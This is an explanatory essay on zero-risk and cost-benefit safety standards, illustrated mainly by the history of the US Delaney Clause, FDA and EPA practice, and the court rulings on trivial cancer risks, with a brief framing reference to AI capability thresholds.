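# Zero-risk standards and cost-benefit balancing in safety law, and what they suggest for AI capability thresholds

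## What separates an absolute safety standard from one that weighs costs?

Legislatures have limited the harm that industries, products and workplaces may do to people in two broad ways. An absolute standard forbids or requires something regardless of the cost of complying or the benefit forgone. A balancing standard tells a regulator to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The Delaney Clause, an American ban on cancer-causing additives, is a well-known absolute standard. The British duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) takes cost into account but favours safety, and nuclear licensing combines a fixed test with some balancing. AI developers face the same choice when they write capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability meant to trigger set safeguards or a halt.

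A safety standard can be absolute without requiring zero risk. A law can set a limit at which some people will still die, yet exclude any argument about the cost of meeting it.

### Risk, dose and the price of a death

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the chance of that harm arising. A drum of solvent is a hazard even in a locked shed, but the risk depends on who goes near it and how often. Multiplying one person's risk of death by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of deaths. If a million people each face a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of dying from a hazard, about ten of them will die from it. Economists call these statistical deaths because nobody can say in advance who will die.

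Scientists usually estimate the risk from a chemical or from radiation in four steps. They ask whether it causes the harm at all, how the amount of harm (the response) varies with the amount that reaches the body (the dose), how much exposure people really get, and what risk follows from those three answers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took these steps from the National Research Council in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a ruling on cosmetic dyes. The court added that the data always have gaps, and that choosing assumptions to fill them is partly a matter of policy.

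The most important assumption in radiation safety is the linear no-threshold model. Some effects of radiation, such as skin damage, appear only above a certain dose, but the chance of cancer seems to rise with any increase in dose, and no one has established a dose below which the extra chance is zero. Under the model, the extra risk is proportional to the dose, so only a dose of zero adds none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that 100 millirem a year above background would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* For comparison, the average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. An extra 25 millirem a year should add a quarter as much risk as an extra 100, or about 0.09 percentage points, which matches the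 NRC figure reported by *Nuclear News* in *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

Studies of atomic bomb survivors support the assumption down to roughly 10,000 millirem, with cancer deaths rising in proportion to dose. Below that, any increase is hard to detect because about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Cells also repair damaged DNA, which might make small doses less harmful than a linear model implies. But *Nuclear News* cites two very large studies of radiation workers whose results so far support a linear relation for some cancers even at low doses. After considering this evidence in a rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC criticised the way regulators had applied the model at very low doses but found no alternative ready to replace it.

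If a harm has a threshold, meaning a level of exposure below which it does not occur, a regulator can set the limit below that level and satisfy both people who want zero risk and people who want a workable limit. The NRC considered a "go/no-go" system of this kind for radiation but rejected it because there was no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. Without a threshold, any limit above zero leaves some expected deaths, and someone has to decide how many to accept.

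Under a balancing standard, that decision depends partly on money. The value of preventing a fatality is the sum a government uses for one statistical death avoided, not the price of any named person's life. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed treating a small cut in the chance of death as something people buy, as Keating (2018) recounts in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2m to prevent one expected death.

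Some standards put a price on preventing a death indirectly, by pricing another unit. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding radiation dose. A person-rem is a dose of one rem, or 1,000 millirem, to one person. The commission estimates that 100 millirem a year for 70 years, or 7 rem in total, adds 0.35 percentage points of risk, which is about 1 in 2,000 per rem. Preventing one death therefore means avoiding about 2,000 person-rem, which at $5,200 each costs a little over $10m.

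Researchers who study decisions call a rule noncompensatory if failing one test cannot be made up for by doing well on others. In a driving test, for example, a candidate who runs a red light fails no matter how well they park. Cost-benefit analysis is compensatory, since a large enough gain in one thing can always make up for a loss in another. Absolute safety standards are noncompensatory, and most of the dispute about them is over whether safety should ever be treated this way.

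### Five forms of standard

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating sorts American safety law into three families: standards that require a safe level, those that require whatever is feasible, and those that require only precautions worth their cost. An outright zero-risk ban is stricter than Keating's safe level, and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) falls between feasibility and cost-benefit analysis. Cost carries more weight at each step from the zero-risk ban to cost-benefit analysis.

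A regulator applying a zero-risk ban decides only the factual question of whether a substance or activity causes the forbidden harm. If it does, the ban applies, and the regulator may not consider how small the risk is, what the ban will cost, or how useful the substance or activity is.

Under a fixed health or safety limit, the size of the risk matters. The regulator decides what level of exposure is safe and whether the activity stays below it, and is not allowed to consider the cost of meeting that level. Keating's example is the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which allows pesticide residues on food only where there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra margin for infants and children. In Keating's reading, "safe" means free of significant risk, so a small remaining risk is lawful. Agencies differ on where significance begins. Pappas reports that the US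 workplace safety regulator, OSHA, regards one death per 1,000 workers as significant, while guidance from its sister research institute aims to keep added cancers to one per 10,000. A legislature that sets the limit itself may well have considered costs, but the regulator who later enforces it is not allowed to.

Feasibility standards consider cost only as a measure of what an industry can bear. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the "maximum degree of reduction" in hazardous air pollutants that the regulator finds achievable, taking cost into account. The regulator considers how far the industry can go with available technology and still survive, but does not weigh the cost of the last reductions against their health benefits. Driesen (2004), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, describes the principle as pushing standards as far as they will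 go without causing widespread plant shutdowns.

Under ALARP, the regulator again compares cost with benefit, but the comparison favors safety. It asks whether the cost of a further precaution, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator has to prove that it would, and the regulator may not excuse an operator merely because the cost is somewhat higher than the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also forbids operators from basing an ALARP case on cost-benefit analysis alone or using such analysis to justify falling short of established good practice.

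Cost-benefit analysis assigns a monetary value to every cost and benefit, then selects the option with the largest net benefit. In principle, it can include any consideration. An avoided death counts only for its assigned value, and the regulator may not choose a safer option if its net benefit is smaller. Keating objects that this method ignores who suffers the harm and who gains. Defenders reply that spending more on a precaution than it is worth leaves society poorer.

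### One risk under all five

Suppose an industry exposes a million people to a lifetime death risk of 1 in 100,000, which means ten expected deaths. Option A is a filter that costs £30m and cuts the risk to 1 in a million, leaving one expected death. Option B is a ban that costs £200m, closes the industry and eliminates the risk. The government values each death avoided at £2m, so A brings £18m of benefit and B brings £20m.

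| Standard | Option A: £30m, 9 deaths avoided | Option B: £200m, 10 deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk ban | Not enough, since one expected death remains | Required |
| Fixed limit of 1 in a million | Required | Not required, since A meets the limit |
| Feasibility | Required, if the industry can carry £30m | Not required, since it closes the industry |
| ALARP, disproportion factor of 3 | Required: the cost is 1.7 times the benefit | Not required: the cost is 10 times the benefit |
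| Cost-benefit analysis | Rejected: net loss of £12m | Rejected: net loss of £180m |

The disproportion factor is how many times a measure's benefit an operator must be willing to spend on it. At a factor of 3, an operator must adopt a measure with £18m of benefit under ALARP if it costs up to £54m. B looks even worse compared with A than with doing nothing, because it costs another £170m to prevent one more death, 85 times the official value of preventing a death.

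Three of the five standards agree on A, but which standards require the filter depends on its price. If it costs less than £18m, cost-benefit analysis requires it too. Above £54m, ALARP no longer does. A feasibility rule requires the filter until the industry can no longer afford it. The fixed limit requires it even then, so an industry that could not pay would have to close, as it would under a ban.

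The standards are ranked by what they accept as an excuse, so a stricter one does not guarantee less risk. A lax absolute limit can protect people less than an honest comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose the filter costs only £10m and the legislature has set its fixed limit at 1 in 50,000. The industry already meets that limit, so it would not have to install the filter, but under cost-benefit analysis it would. Keating allows for such cases by writing only that the standards "normally" line up from strictest to loosest.

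The example is simplified. It treats the risk figures as known, counts only deaths, and includes two options where a real regulator might have twenty. It leaves out any risks from whatever people would use instead of the banned product. The feasibility verdict also depends on a risk of 1 in 100,000 being large enough to regulate, which it would not be under OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000.

The example also leaves out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. This omission matters because cancers often appear decades after exposure. HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5 percent a year for health benefits. If all nine deaths would have fallen 30 years from now, that rate reduces A's benefit from £18m to about £11.5m. The cost, paid today, is then 2.6 times the benefit. A still passes with a factor of 3, but fails with the factor of 2 that HSE's rule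 of thumb gives for low risks to the public. At the 3.5 percent that the British Treasury recommends for ordinary costs and benefits, A would fail both. A verdict under ALARP can therefore depend on the discount rate, which is not needed to apply a fixed limit or a ban.

### Wording, trigger and exception

People who call a rule "absolute" may be referring to whether its wording requires a result or allows for judgement, what finding someone must make before it applies, or who, if anyone, may grant an exception. A rule can be strict in one of these respects and loose in another.

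Under the Delaney Clause for colour additives, officials who find that an additive induces cancer in people or animals must refuse to approve it, a rule whose form the D.C. Circuit described as "If A, then B". Officials have considerable discretion in judging which tests are appropriate and what the results show, but none once they have made the finding. The government's position in 1960 was that if science ever established safe doses of carcinogens, it would ask Congress for the power to allow them.

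Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes risks above certain numerical levels as unacceptable. Some of those levels, such as the dose limits for workers, are law. The rest are policy, and ONR will let a plant run above one of them if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term and, if operation is to continue, has a clear plan for doing so later. ONR allows this because some stores of dangerous material cannot be made safer by switching them off.

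## What did the Delaney Clause forbid, and how did the FDA apply it?

The Delaney Clause is a set of three clauses in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what companies may add to food. Congress passed the clause for food additives in 1958, the one for colour additives in 1960 and the one for animal drugs in 1968. They are named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a House inquiry into chemicals in food.

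Each clause adds a restriction to a general rule that a company must show its additive to be safe, which the House committee explained as a reasonable certainty of no harm. Under the 1958 clause, the FDA may not treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" when people or animals eat it, or if other "appropriate" tests show that it does. A colour additive that causes cancer "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" (listing is how the FDA approves colours). For colours that nobody swallows, such as hair dye, the tests must be appropriate to that use. The animal drug clause repeats the ban but exempts drugs that leave no detectable residue in meat, milk or eggs.

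Even under the general rule, the FDA had always held that it could not consider an additive's benefits, according to *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988). A useful but unsafe additive would therefore fail with or without the Delaney Clause. The clause's added restriction was that the FDA could no longer consider how large a cancer risk was.

### How the ban became law

The FDA did not want the clause in 1958. Its parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, had drafted a bill that required safety and did not mention cancer, and the FDA's commissioner told the House that he saw no reason to single out one disease. The House committee left the clause out of the bill it reported on 28 July. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), Delaney had persuaded the committee to add it by the floor debate on 13 August, apparently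 because its members badly wanted his support.

The department accepted the clause after rewriting it. Delaney's draft would have banned anything that caused cancer in any test animal by any route of exposure. Because researchers could produce tumours by injecting animals with sugar or olive oil, the department limited the clause to "appropriate" tests. The Senate committee then reported that the bill meant the same with or without the clause, and lawyers defending the FDA quoted that remark nearly thirty years later.

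By 1960 the department had changed sides. Its secretary, Arthur Flemming, asked Congress to ban carcinogenic colours in a bill that let the FDA set safe limits for other toxic colours. Setting a limit requires a known safe dose, and Flemming testified that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to find one for a carcinogen. He wanted scientists to have full discretion in deciding whether a substance caused cancer, and assured the committee that one unexplained tumour in one rat would not be enough evidence. But once scientists had decided that a substance did cause cancer, he thought officials had nothing left to judge, since they had no basis for choosing a limit. He promised to return to Congress if research ever identified a safe dose, because he thought elected representatives should examine the evidence themselves.

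This argument rested on ignorance about doses and did not depend on believing that every cancer risk, however small, was intolerable. Some scientists already doubted that every carcinogen was dangerous at every dose. Francis Ray of the University of Florida had told the House in the earlier hearings that some carcinogens might have a safe dose, but that Congress should assume otherwise for the time being. Maurice Seevers of the University of Michigan thought every substance had a harmless dose and warned against restricting officials' discretion.

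In 1960 the House committee considered amendments that would have let the FDA permit minute amounts of a carcinogen if scientists judged them probably harmless. It rejected all the amendments because they would weaken the clause, so the committee probably did not overlook very small risks.

### What officials could still decide

The ban applied only after someone decided that a substance was an "additive", that it "induced cancer" and that the tests showing this were "appropriate". The FDA found leeway in interpreting each of these terms.

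The definition of "additive" had large gaps from the start. Congress had passed a separate pesticide law in 1954 that let the FDA weigh consumers' health against the need for an adequate food supply. Pesticide residues on raw crops were therefore not food additives, and residues in processed food were lawful if their concentration stayed within the limit for the raw crop. Processed food could therefore legally contain a carcinogenic pesticide. The National Research Council attributes this partly to haste and partly to a belief that farmers needed pesticides, whereas many additives only made food more attractive.

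The definition also excluded substances that the government had approved for use in food before 1958. This mattered for nitrite, a preservative that prevents botulism in cured meat. In 1979 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture asked the Attorney General whether they could phase nitrite out slowly if a new study showed that it caused cancer. He replied that once they found that it did, only Congress could allow its continued use. The Department of Agriculture later found evidence of a pre-1958 approval that covered poultry as well as red meat, which largely resolved the problem.

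The FDA itself created other gaps in the clause. PCBs, a group of carcinogenic industrial chemicals, had polluted rivers and got into fish. People who used PCBs could hardly deny that they expected this, so on a literal reading PCBs were additives and all contaminated fish was illegal. The FDA avoided that result by deciding that a contaminant with no function in food was not an additive.

The phrase "induce cancer" left room for scientific judgement, for instance about whether benign tumours counted or whether a positive result in one sex of one species was enough. In 1973 the FDA went further with selenium, a nutrient that farmers wanted to add to animal feed. Selenium had caused liver tumours in laboratory animals, but only at doses high enough to damage the liver first, which did not happen below 0.5 parts per million in the diet. The FDA concluded that the clause did not cover a substance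 that caused cancer only in this indirect way. Flemming had promised to return to Congress if scientists found a threshold. The FDA now believed it had one, but it approved selenium on its own authority, and nobody formally objected.

The FDA also relied on the word "appropriate" when it judged lead acetate, the colouring in a hair dye called Grecian Formula. Lead causes cancer in animals that eat it, and a study with radioactive tracers showed that a little of the dye's lead passed through the scalp. Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) gives the amount as about half a microgram per application, compared with 35 micrograms or more already in a normal person's blood. In 1980 the FDA estimated a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million and ruled that feeding studies were not appropriate for judging a hair dye. Merrill thinks the FDA reasoned backwards, because it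 seemed to have decided that the dye was safe and then inferred that feeding studies must be the wrong tests.

Merrill counts only four times that the FDA relied on the Delaney Clause to keep a substance out of food. Companies rarely sought approval for a known carcinogen, so the hard cases were products already on sale.

### Why zero became stricter every year

A ban on any amount of a substance can be enforced only down to the smallest amount a laboratory can measure. In the mid-1950s, chemists usually reported less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide as zero. New methods of separating mixtures then made their tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. In 1980–82, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in a survey of 120 foods, and 39 of those were at levels the tests of 1955 would probably have missed.

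Suppose a wrapper leaves 0.01 parts per million of a carcinogen in cheese. Laboratory tests can't detect so little, so the wrapper stays on the market. Decades later, a more sensitive test finds the carcinogen, which makes it an illegal additive even though neither the law nor the danger from the cheese has changed. If the law had set a limit of 0.05 parts per million, the wrapper would have stayed legal.

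Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. In 1957, a National Cancer Institute scientist who argued for a ban could name only four direct food additives, eight colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets. In 1984, the biochemist Bruce Ames reported that the institute had tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60 percent of them carcinogenic. That share overstates how common carcinogens are, because the testers had picked suspicious chemicals, but the clause's supporters had expected far fewer.

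As the ban reached more substances, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet accounted for nearly a third of all cancers and that additives, including pesticides, accounted for no more than 1 percent. By their estimate, the ban could prevent only a small share of cancers.

### Packaging and impurities

In 1977 Coca-Cola was about to sell drinks in plastic bottles made by Monsanto. The plastic contained traces of acrylonitrile, which unfinished tests suggested was a carcinogen. FDA scientists had detected acrylonitrile leaking from the first version of the bottle under extreme conditions. Monsanto redesigned it, and a test sensitive to ten parts per billion then found no leakage. The FDA banned the new bottle anyway, because it calculated from the earlier results that some acrylonitrile must still be getting into the drink.

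The D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979). Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that the FDA had "latitude inherent in the statutory scheme" to not treat a substance as an "additive" if the amount was trivial and clearly raised no health concern. Lawyers call this a de minimis exception, meaning the law does not cover risks too small to matter. The decision was narrower than it later came to seem, because it concerned what counts as an additive, which the statute defines loosely as anything that may "reasonably be expected" to get into food. The FDA had not formally found that acrylonitrile caused cancer, and the court did not discuss the Delaney Clause.

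The FDA eventually approved the bottle under a policy it had developed for colours. In the 1970s it found that several old dyes contained traces of carcinogenic impurities, although the dyes themselves did not cause cancer in tests. It had generally refused such additives before, except where the impurity was lead or arsenic, which are in almost everything. Under the "constituents policy" it announced in 1982, the Delaney Clause applied only to the additive as a whole, so it did not ban a dye if the dye, impurities included, did not cause cancer in test animals. The FDA then estimated the risk from the impurity and decided under the general safety rule whether that risk was significant.

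The FDA approved a dye called Green No. 6, whose estimated risk was between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 150 million. Glenn Scott, a persistent litigant, challenged the approval of a related dye, Green No. 5, which contained less of the same impurity. He argued that an additive containing a carcinogen was itself carcinogenic. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Scott v. FDA* (1984), in an opinion that Merrill calls perfunctory.

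Scott had a point, because a study of a few hundred animals cannot reveal a risk of one in several million. A dye can therefore pass the test because the study is too small to show the effect of its impurity. Cooper accepts that such a dye presumably causes some cancer, whether or not ordinary animal tests can detect it. The constituents policy is easier to defend as a judgement that the risk is tiny than as a finding that the additive does not induce cancer.

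### When is there "no residue"?

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that makes livestock grow faster and causes cancer. DES products that the FDA had approved before the clause passed in 1958 stayed on sale, but the FDA refused new applications. This gave the established sellers an advantage, which Congress removed in 1962 with the "DES proviso". The proviso lets the FDA approve a carcinogenic drug or feed additive if it does not harm the animals and "no residue of the additive will be found" in food from them, using a test method the FDA chooses.

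No method can prove that a residue is completely absent. As Cooper points out, requiring such proof would have created an exception that nobody could use. But later tests may find a residue that earlier ones missed. Representative Leonor Sullivan warned Congress of this in 1962, citing chickens that the government had spent $10 million removing from the market after better tests showed a carcinogen in their skin. Congress rejected her amendment to delete the proviso.

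DES soon proved her right. Until 1971, farmers had to stop feeding it to cattle 48 hours before slaughter, and tests found none in the liver after that interval. Better tests then did find it, and they still found it after the FDA extended the period to seven days. A tracer study of DES implants, which release the drug slowly, detected traces 120 days after implantation. The FDA withdrew approval for good in 1979, after a long court fight.

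The FDA had meanwhile been looking for a stable rule. It had first asked for the best available test, which meant revising approvals whenever chemists improved their methods. Then it generally asked for a test that could detect two parts per billion of any drug, even though some carcinogens are far more potent than others. In 1973 it proposed basing the required sensitivity on risk. Its scientists would use animal studies to estimate how much residue in food would give a person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, a figure later relaxed to 1 in a million. The company would then have to supply a test able to detect that amount, and the FDA would treat the food as having "no residue" if the test found nothing.

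Under the version that it adopted in 1987, the FDA could even treat a residue detected by the approved test as "no residue", provided the risk was below one in a million. Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) that the FDA could not do this. It could, however, refuse a drug for lack of a sensitive enough test, and it did not have to adopt every better test.

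The practical difference may be small. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in a footnote that the FDA could get much the same result by approving a test that detects residues only down to the level of significant risk. Smaller residues would then be lawful because the official test would miss them. The FDA deleted its old definition in December 2002 (*Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*, 2002). Since January 2003, residues have had to be undetectable or below the detection limit of the approved method, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2003).

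### Saccharin

The FDA could use none of these routes for saccharin, an artificial sweetener that Americans had used since the early 1900s. In 1977 a Canadian government study found that it caused malignant tumours in male rats. The FDA already regulated saccharin as an additive, people ate it directly, and the study indicated that the sweetener itself, not an impurity, caused the tumours. A hurried FDA estimate also put the chance of bladder cancer at 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the one-in-a-million level that the agency treated as insignificant elsewhere.

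In April 1977 the FDA proposed a ban on saccharin in food and soft drinks. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress responded by barring the FDA for two years from acting on the existing animal evidence, and had renewed this moratorium four times by 1988. Congress left the Delaney Clause in force for everything else.

Even without the Delaney Clause, the general safety rule would have led the FDA to the same unpopular ban on saccharin. Some consumer advocates therefore suspected the FDA of invoking the clause to discredit it. For the same reason, the episode is weaker evidence against the clause than it looks.

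### Evasion or adaptation?

Merrill was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977 and Cooper from 1977 to 1979, so both knew these decisions first-hand. Merrill thinks the clause was bad policy and would repeal it. In his view it banned trivial risks, favoured old products over new ones and tempted officials to order yet another study when a popular ingredient came under suspicion. He thinks the FDA's manoeuvres increased consumers' cancer risk very slightly.

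Merrill treats the FDA's decisions up to 1984 as arguably lawful, because the agency always tied them to words that Congress had left open and to problems that it had not foreseen. In 1986, however, the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that it accepted were themselves animal carcinogens, because it judged the risk to people trivial. Under that approach the clause would never change the outcome, since an additive with a trivial risk would be exempt and one with a larger risk would fail the general safety rule anyway. Merrill agrees with the D.C. Circuit, which overturned the approvals in 1987.

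The FDA's defenders thought it was carrying out Congress's purpose with better science. Congress had banned carcinogens because nobody could estimate the risk from a small dose. By the 1980s scientists could at least put an upper limit on that risk, and banning a dye with a negligible risk would make nobody safer. They also pointed to three senators who had agreed on the Senate floor in 1960 that the FDA should apply the clause under a "rule of reason". Cooper gives the defenders some support, saying that the policy developed logically from one problem to the next and that the FDA could not responsibly have left the DES exception unusable, though even he calls the last step debatable.

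The case for adapting the clause is good for DES and PCBs, because a literal reading would have made an exception useless in the first case and outlawed fish from polluted rivers in the second. The case is much weaker for the dyes. Flemming had told Congress that science might one day identify safe doses, and that Congress should then decide what to do. The three senators spoke a week after both chambers had passed the bill, and they never explained what a rule of reason would allow.

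Still, the FDA had little reason to expect help from Congress. It knew from the saccharin case that legislators would protect a popular product without changing the general rule. Almost none of the food safety bills that followed proposed to repeal the clause.

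## Can a regulator ignore a trivial risk when the statute says none?

In August 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after finding that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. It had faulted the tests on the lead in hair dye, but it called these tests state of the art. It admitted that a literal reading of the Delaney Clause would ban both dyes, but approved them because it thought the risk to people was too small to matter.

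A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from using the dyes in products such as lipstick, face powder and bubble bath. Its worst-case figures were 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA described such risks as "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to exempt them under the de minimis doctrine. It also proposed exempting any additive with a lifetime risk below 1 in a million.

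That cut-off was much looser than it had to be to allow these dyes. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk, a dye right at the cut-off would have caused 240 cancers over their lifetimes. Red No. 19 would have caused about 27, and Orange No. 17 probably none.

### The court's reluctant answer

Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals, and the D.C. Circuit overturned them in *Public Citizen v. Young*. Judge Stephen Williams began by agreeing with the FDA about the risk. Eating one peanut every 250 days carries a 1-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer if the peanut contains the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison. So does spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. The riskier of the two dyes posed one-ninth of that risk.

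Williams also accepted that courts usually presume a de minimis exception. The same court had earlier held that agencies probably have the power to make such exceptions "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid". The presumption exists partly to save officials' time, but that didn't help the FDA, which had done extra work to show that the risks were trivial. It also exists to prevent absurd or futile results, and Williams thought that banning these dyes might well be absurd or futile. The court had recently read the Clean Air Act's requirement of "an ample margin of safety" as allowing some acceptable risk. The case therefore depended on whether Congress had been extraordinarily rigid in this statute.

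The clause's absolute wording suggested that Congress had allowed no exception for trivial risks, and so did the neighbouring provision. For every other hazard, Congress had told the FDA to consider several factors, including how much of a colour people were likely to consume. It gave no such instruction for colours that the FDA had found to be carcinogenic.

The legislative history weakened the FDA's position, since the House committee had refused in 1960 to exempt minute amounts that scientists thought probably harmless. The FDA pointed out that it was claiming only that the risk was tiny, not that it knew of a harmless dose. Williams replied that this was a weaker argument for an exemption. If Congress would not let officials approve doses they believed to be harmless, it could hardly have meant to let them approve doses with a small but real risk.

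The FDA's defenders also relied on the senators who had said the agency should apply the clause under a "rule of reason". The senators took the phrase from a scientific panel's report, which defined it as reading a statute to reach the results the legislature intended. Williams found this circular, because the court had to decide what the legislature intended.

After Public Citizen sued, the FDA had also argued that whether a substance would "induce cancer" was a regulatory judgement, so a substance could cause tumours in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. Williams thought this amounted to the same exemption. High-dose animal tests were already standard in 1960, and Congress had known that the FDA would rely on them.

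He was not sure the result was sensible, and he described how the ban could make people less safe. The clause applies only to carcinogens, while dyes that are toxic in other ways need to meet only the general safety rule. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a toxic one with a risk of 1 in 10 million, which would double the danger. As far as he could tell, nobody had mentioned this to Congress. His figures were hypothetical, he did not name a dye that had replaced a safer one, and the general rule limits how dangerous a substitute can be. Still, the objection is serious for any law that bans one kind of harm outright and only limits the others.

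Williams could still see why Congress might have chosen an absolute rule. The public feared cancer, and legislators thought they were giving up very little. Delaney had told the House that colours had no value "except so-called eye appeal". Congress also expected to hear from the FDA if the rule turned out badly. The time for that "may well have arrived", Williams wrote, but the court could not relax the rule itself.

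The cosmetics industry had warned that a strict reading would extend to food, and researchers had linked even vitamins C and D to cancer in animals. Williams replied that the food clause was not before the court. He added that the legal definition of a food additive excludes substances that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), and that Congress would surely step in before anyone banned essential foods.

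### Pesticides in raisins

Five years later, a court considered the food clause in a case about pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits for pesticide residues, and in 1988 it found that four pesticides it had allowed in processed food caused cancer. They included benomyl, allowed in raisins and tomato products, and trifluralin, allowed in mint oils. The EPA kept the approvals and announced that it would no longer apply the clause to negligible risks. It acknowledged that it had enforced the clause literally until then.

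The clause covered these residues only where processing concentrated them above the limit for the raw crop. Suppose grapes contain residue at their limit of 1 part per million, and drying removes three-quarters of their weight. The raisins then contain 4 parts per million, although no one has added more pesticide. If the pesticide causes cancer, the clause bans the residue in the raisins but not in the grapes. The EPA cited the National Research Council's finding that concentration during processing may have little to do with cancer risk. Strict enforcement could therefore remove a safer pesticide and leave a more dangerous one in use.

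In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected the EPA's policy. Judge Mary Schroeder found the wording as clear as the D.C. Circuit had found it for colours, and noted that Congress had re-enacted the clauses several times without objecting to the strict reading. The EPA argued that Congress had not been thinking of pesticides. Schroeder answered that the FDA had provoked Delaney by allowing traces of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. Delaney had told Congress that the door to such approvals "should be slammed shut and locked". Schroeder did not dispute that the EPA's policy might be more enlightened than the law, but she left any change to Congress, which already had bills before it to allow negligible risks.

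The ruling also threatened pesticide use on crops sold fresh. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the EPA's policy was to revoke a pesticide's limit for the raw crop if the pesticide could not lawfully remain in the processed version. Growers could therefore lose a pesticide for fresh grapes because it was not allowed in raisins. By the time of the GAO's report, the EPA had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits named in the case but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw crops.

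### What Congress changed in 1996

Congress settled the problem with the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996, which had broad support from growers, chemical suppliers and environmental groups. The Act left the Delaney Clause in place but changed the definition of a food additive to exclude pesticide residues. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* corrects the many reports at the time that described this as a repeal of the clause. Residues in both raw and processed food now had to meet a single standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm".

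| Residue | Before 1996 | Since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Any pesticide on raw food | Risks weighed against benefits | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| Carcinogen concentrated in processed food | Banned | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| Other pesticide concentrated in processed food | Reasonable certainty of no harm | Reasonable certainty of no harm |

For carcinogens, the House committee expected the EPA to interpret the new standard as a lifetime risk of no more than 1 in a million. The two courts had refused to let agencies create much the same cut-off themselves. The Act therefore relaxed the zero-risk standard for carcinogens in raisins.

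The new health standard was an advance for most other food. The EPA had previously been free to accept a higher risk on a raw crop if the pesticide was useful enough to farmers, and the original version of the 1996 bill would have extended the same weighing to processed food. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against pesticides, points out that the Delaney Clause had covered only a small number of processed foods, while the new standard covered everything.

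Congress also made the EPA count more of the risk. According to the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency must add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and other sources outside work, and include other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. A residue that looks safe on one crop may fail the standard once the EPA adds the other exposures. The agency must find each limit safe for children in particular, and must apply an extra tenfold safety factor for them unless reliable data support a different one. Congress gave the agency ten years to review every existing limit against the new standard.

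Congress kept a narrow exception that lets the EPA consider a pesticide's benefits. The agency may leave an existing limit above the safe level if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater risk or prevents a significant disruption of the food supply. The exception covers only harms with no known safe dose, such as cancer, and the limit must still be safe for children. The added risk may not exceed ten times the safe level in any one year or twice the safe level over a lifetime. If the safe level is a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, the exception allows at most 2 in a million. *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, predicted that the exception would seldom, if ever, be used.

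### Banned as a matter of law

The clause still applies to colours, animal drugs and food additives other than pesticides, and campaigners have used it to force the FDA to act. In 2018, after consumer and environmental groups petitioned and then sued, the FDA withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings that had caused cancer in animals. The FDA's *Food Additive Regulations; Synthetic Flavoring Agents and Adjuvants* (2018) states that all six were safe at the levels in food but that the agency had to withdraw approval anyway. All six also occur naturally. For example, pulegone is in peppermint, myrcene in citrus fruit and pyridine in coffee. The decision covered only the synthetic versions, so a company may still flavour a sweet with pulegone extracted from peppermint. The FDA gave manufacturers two years to change their recipes.

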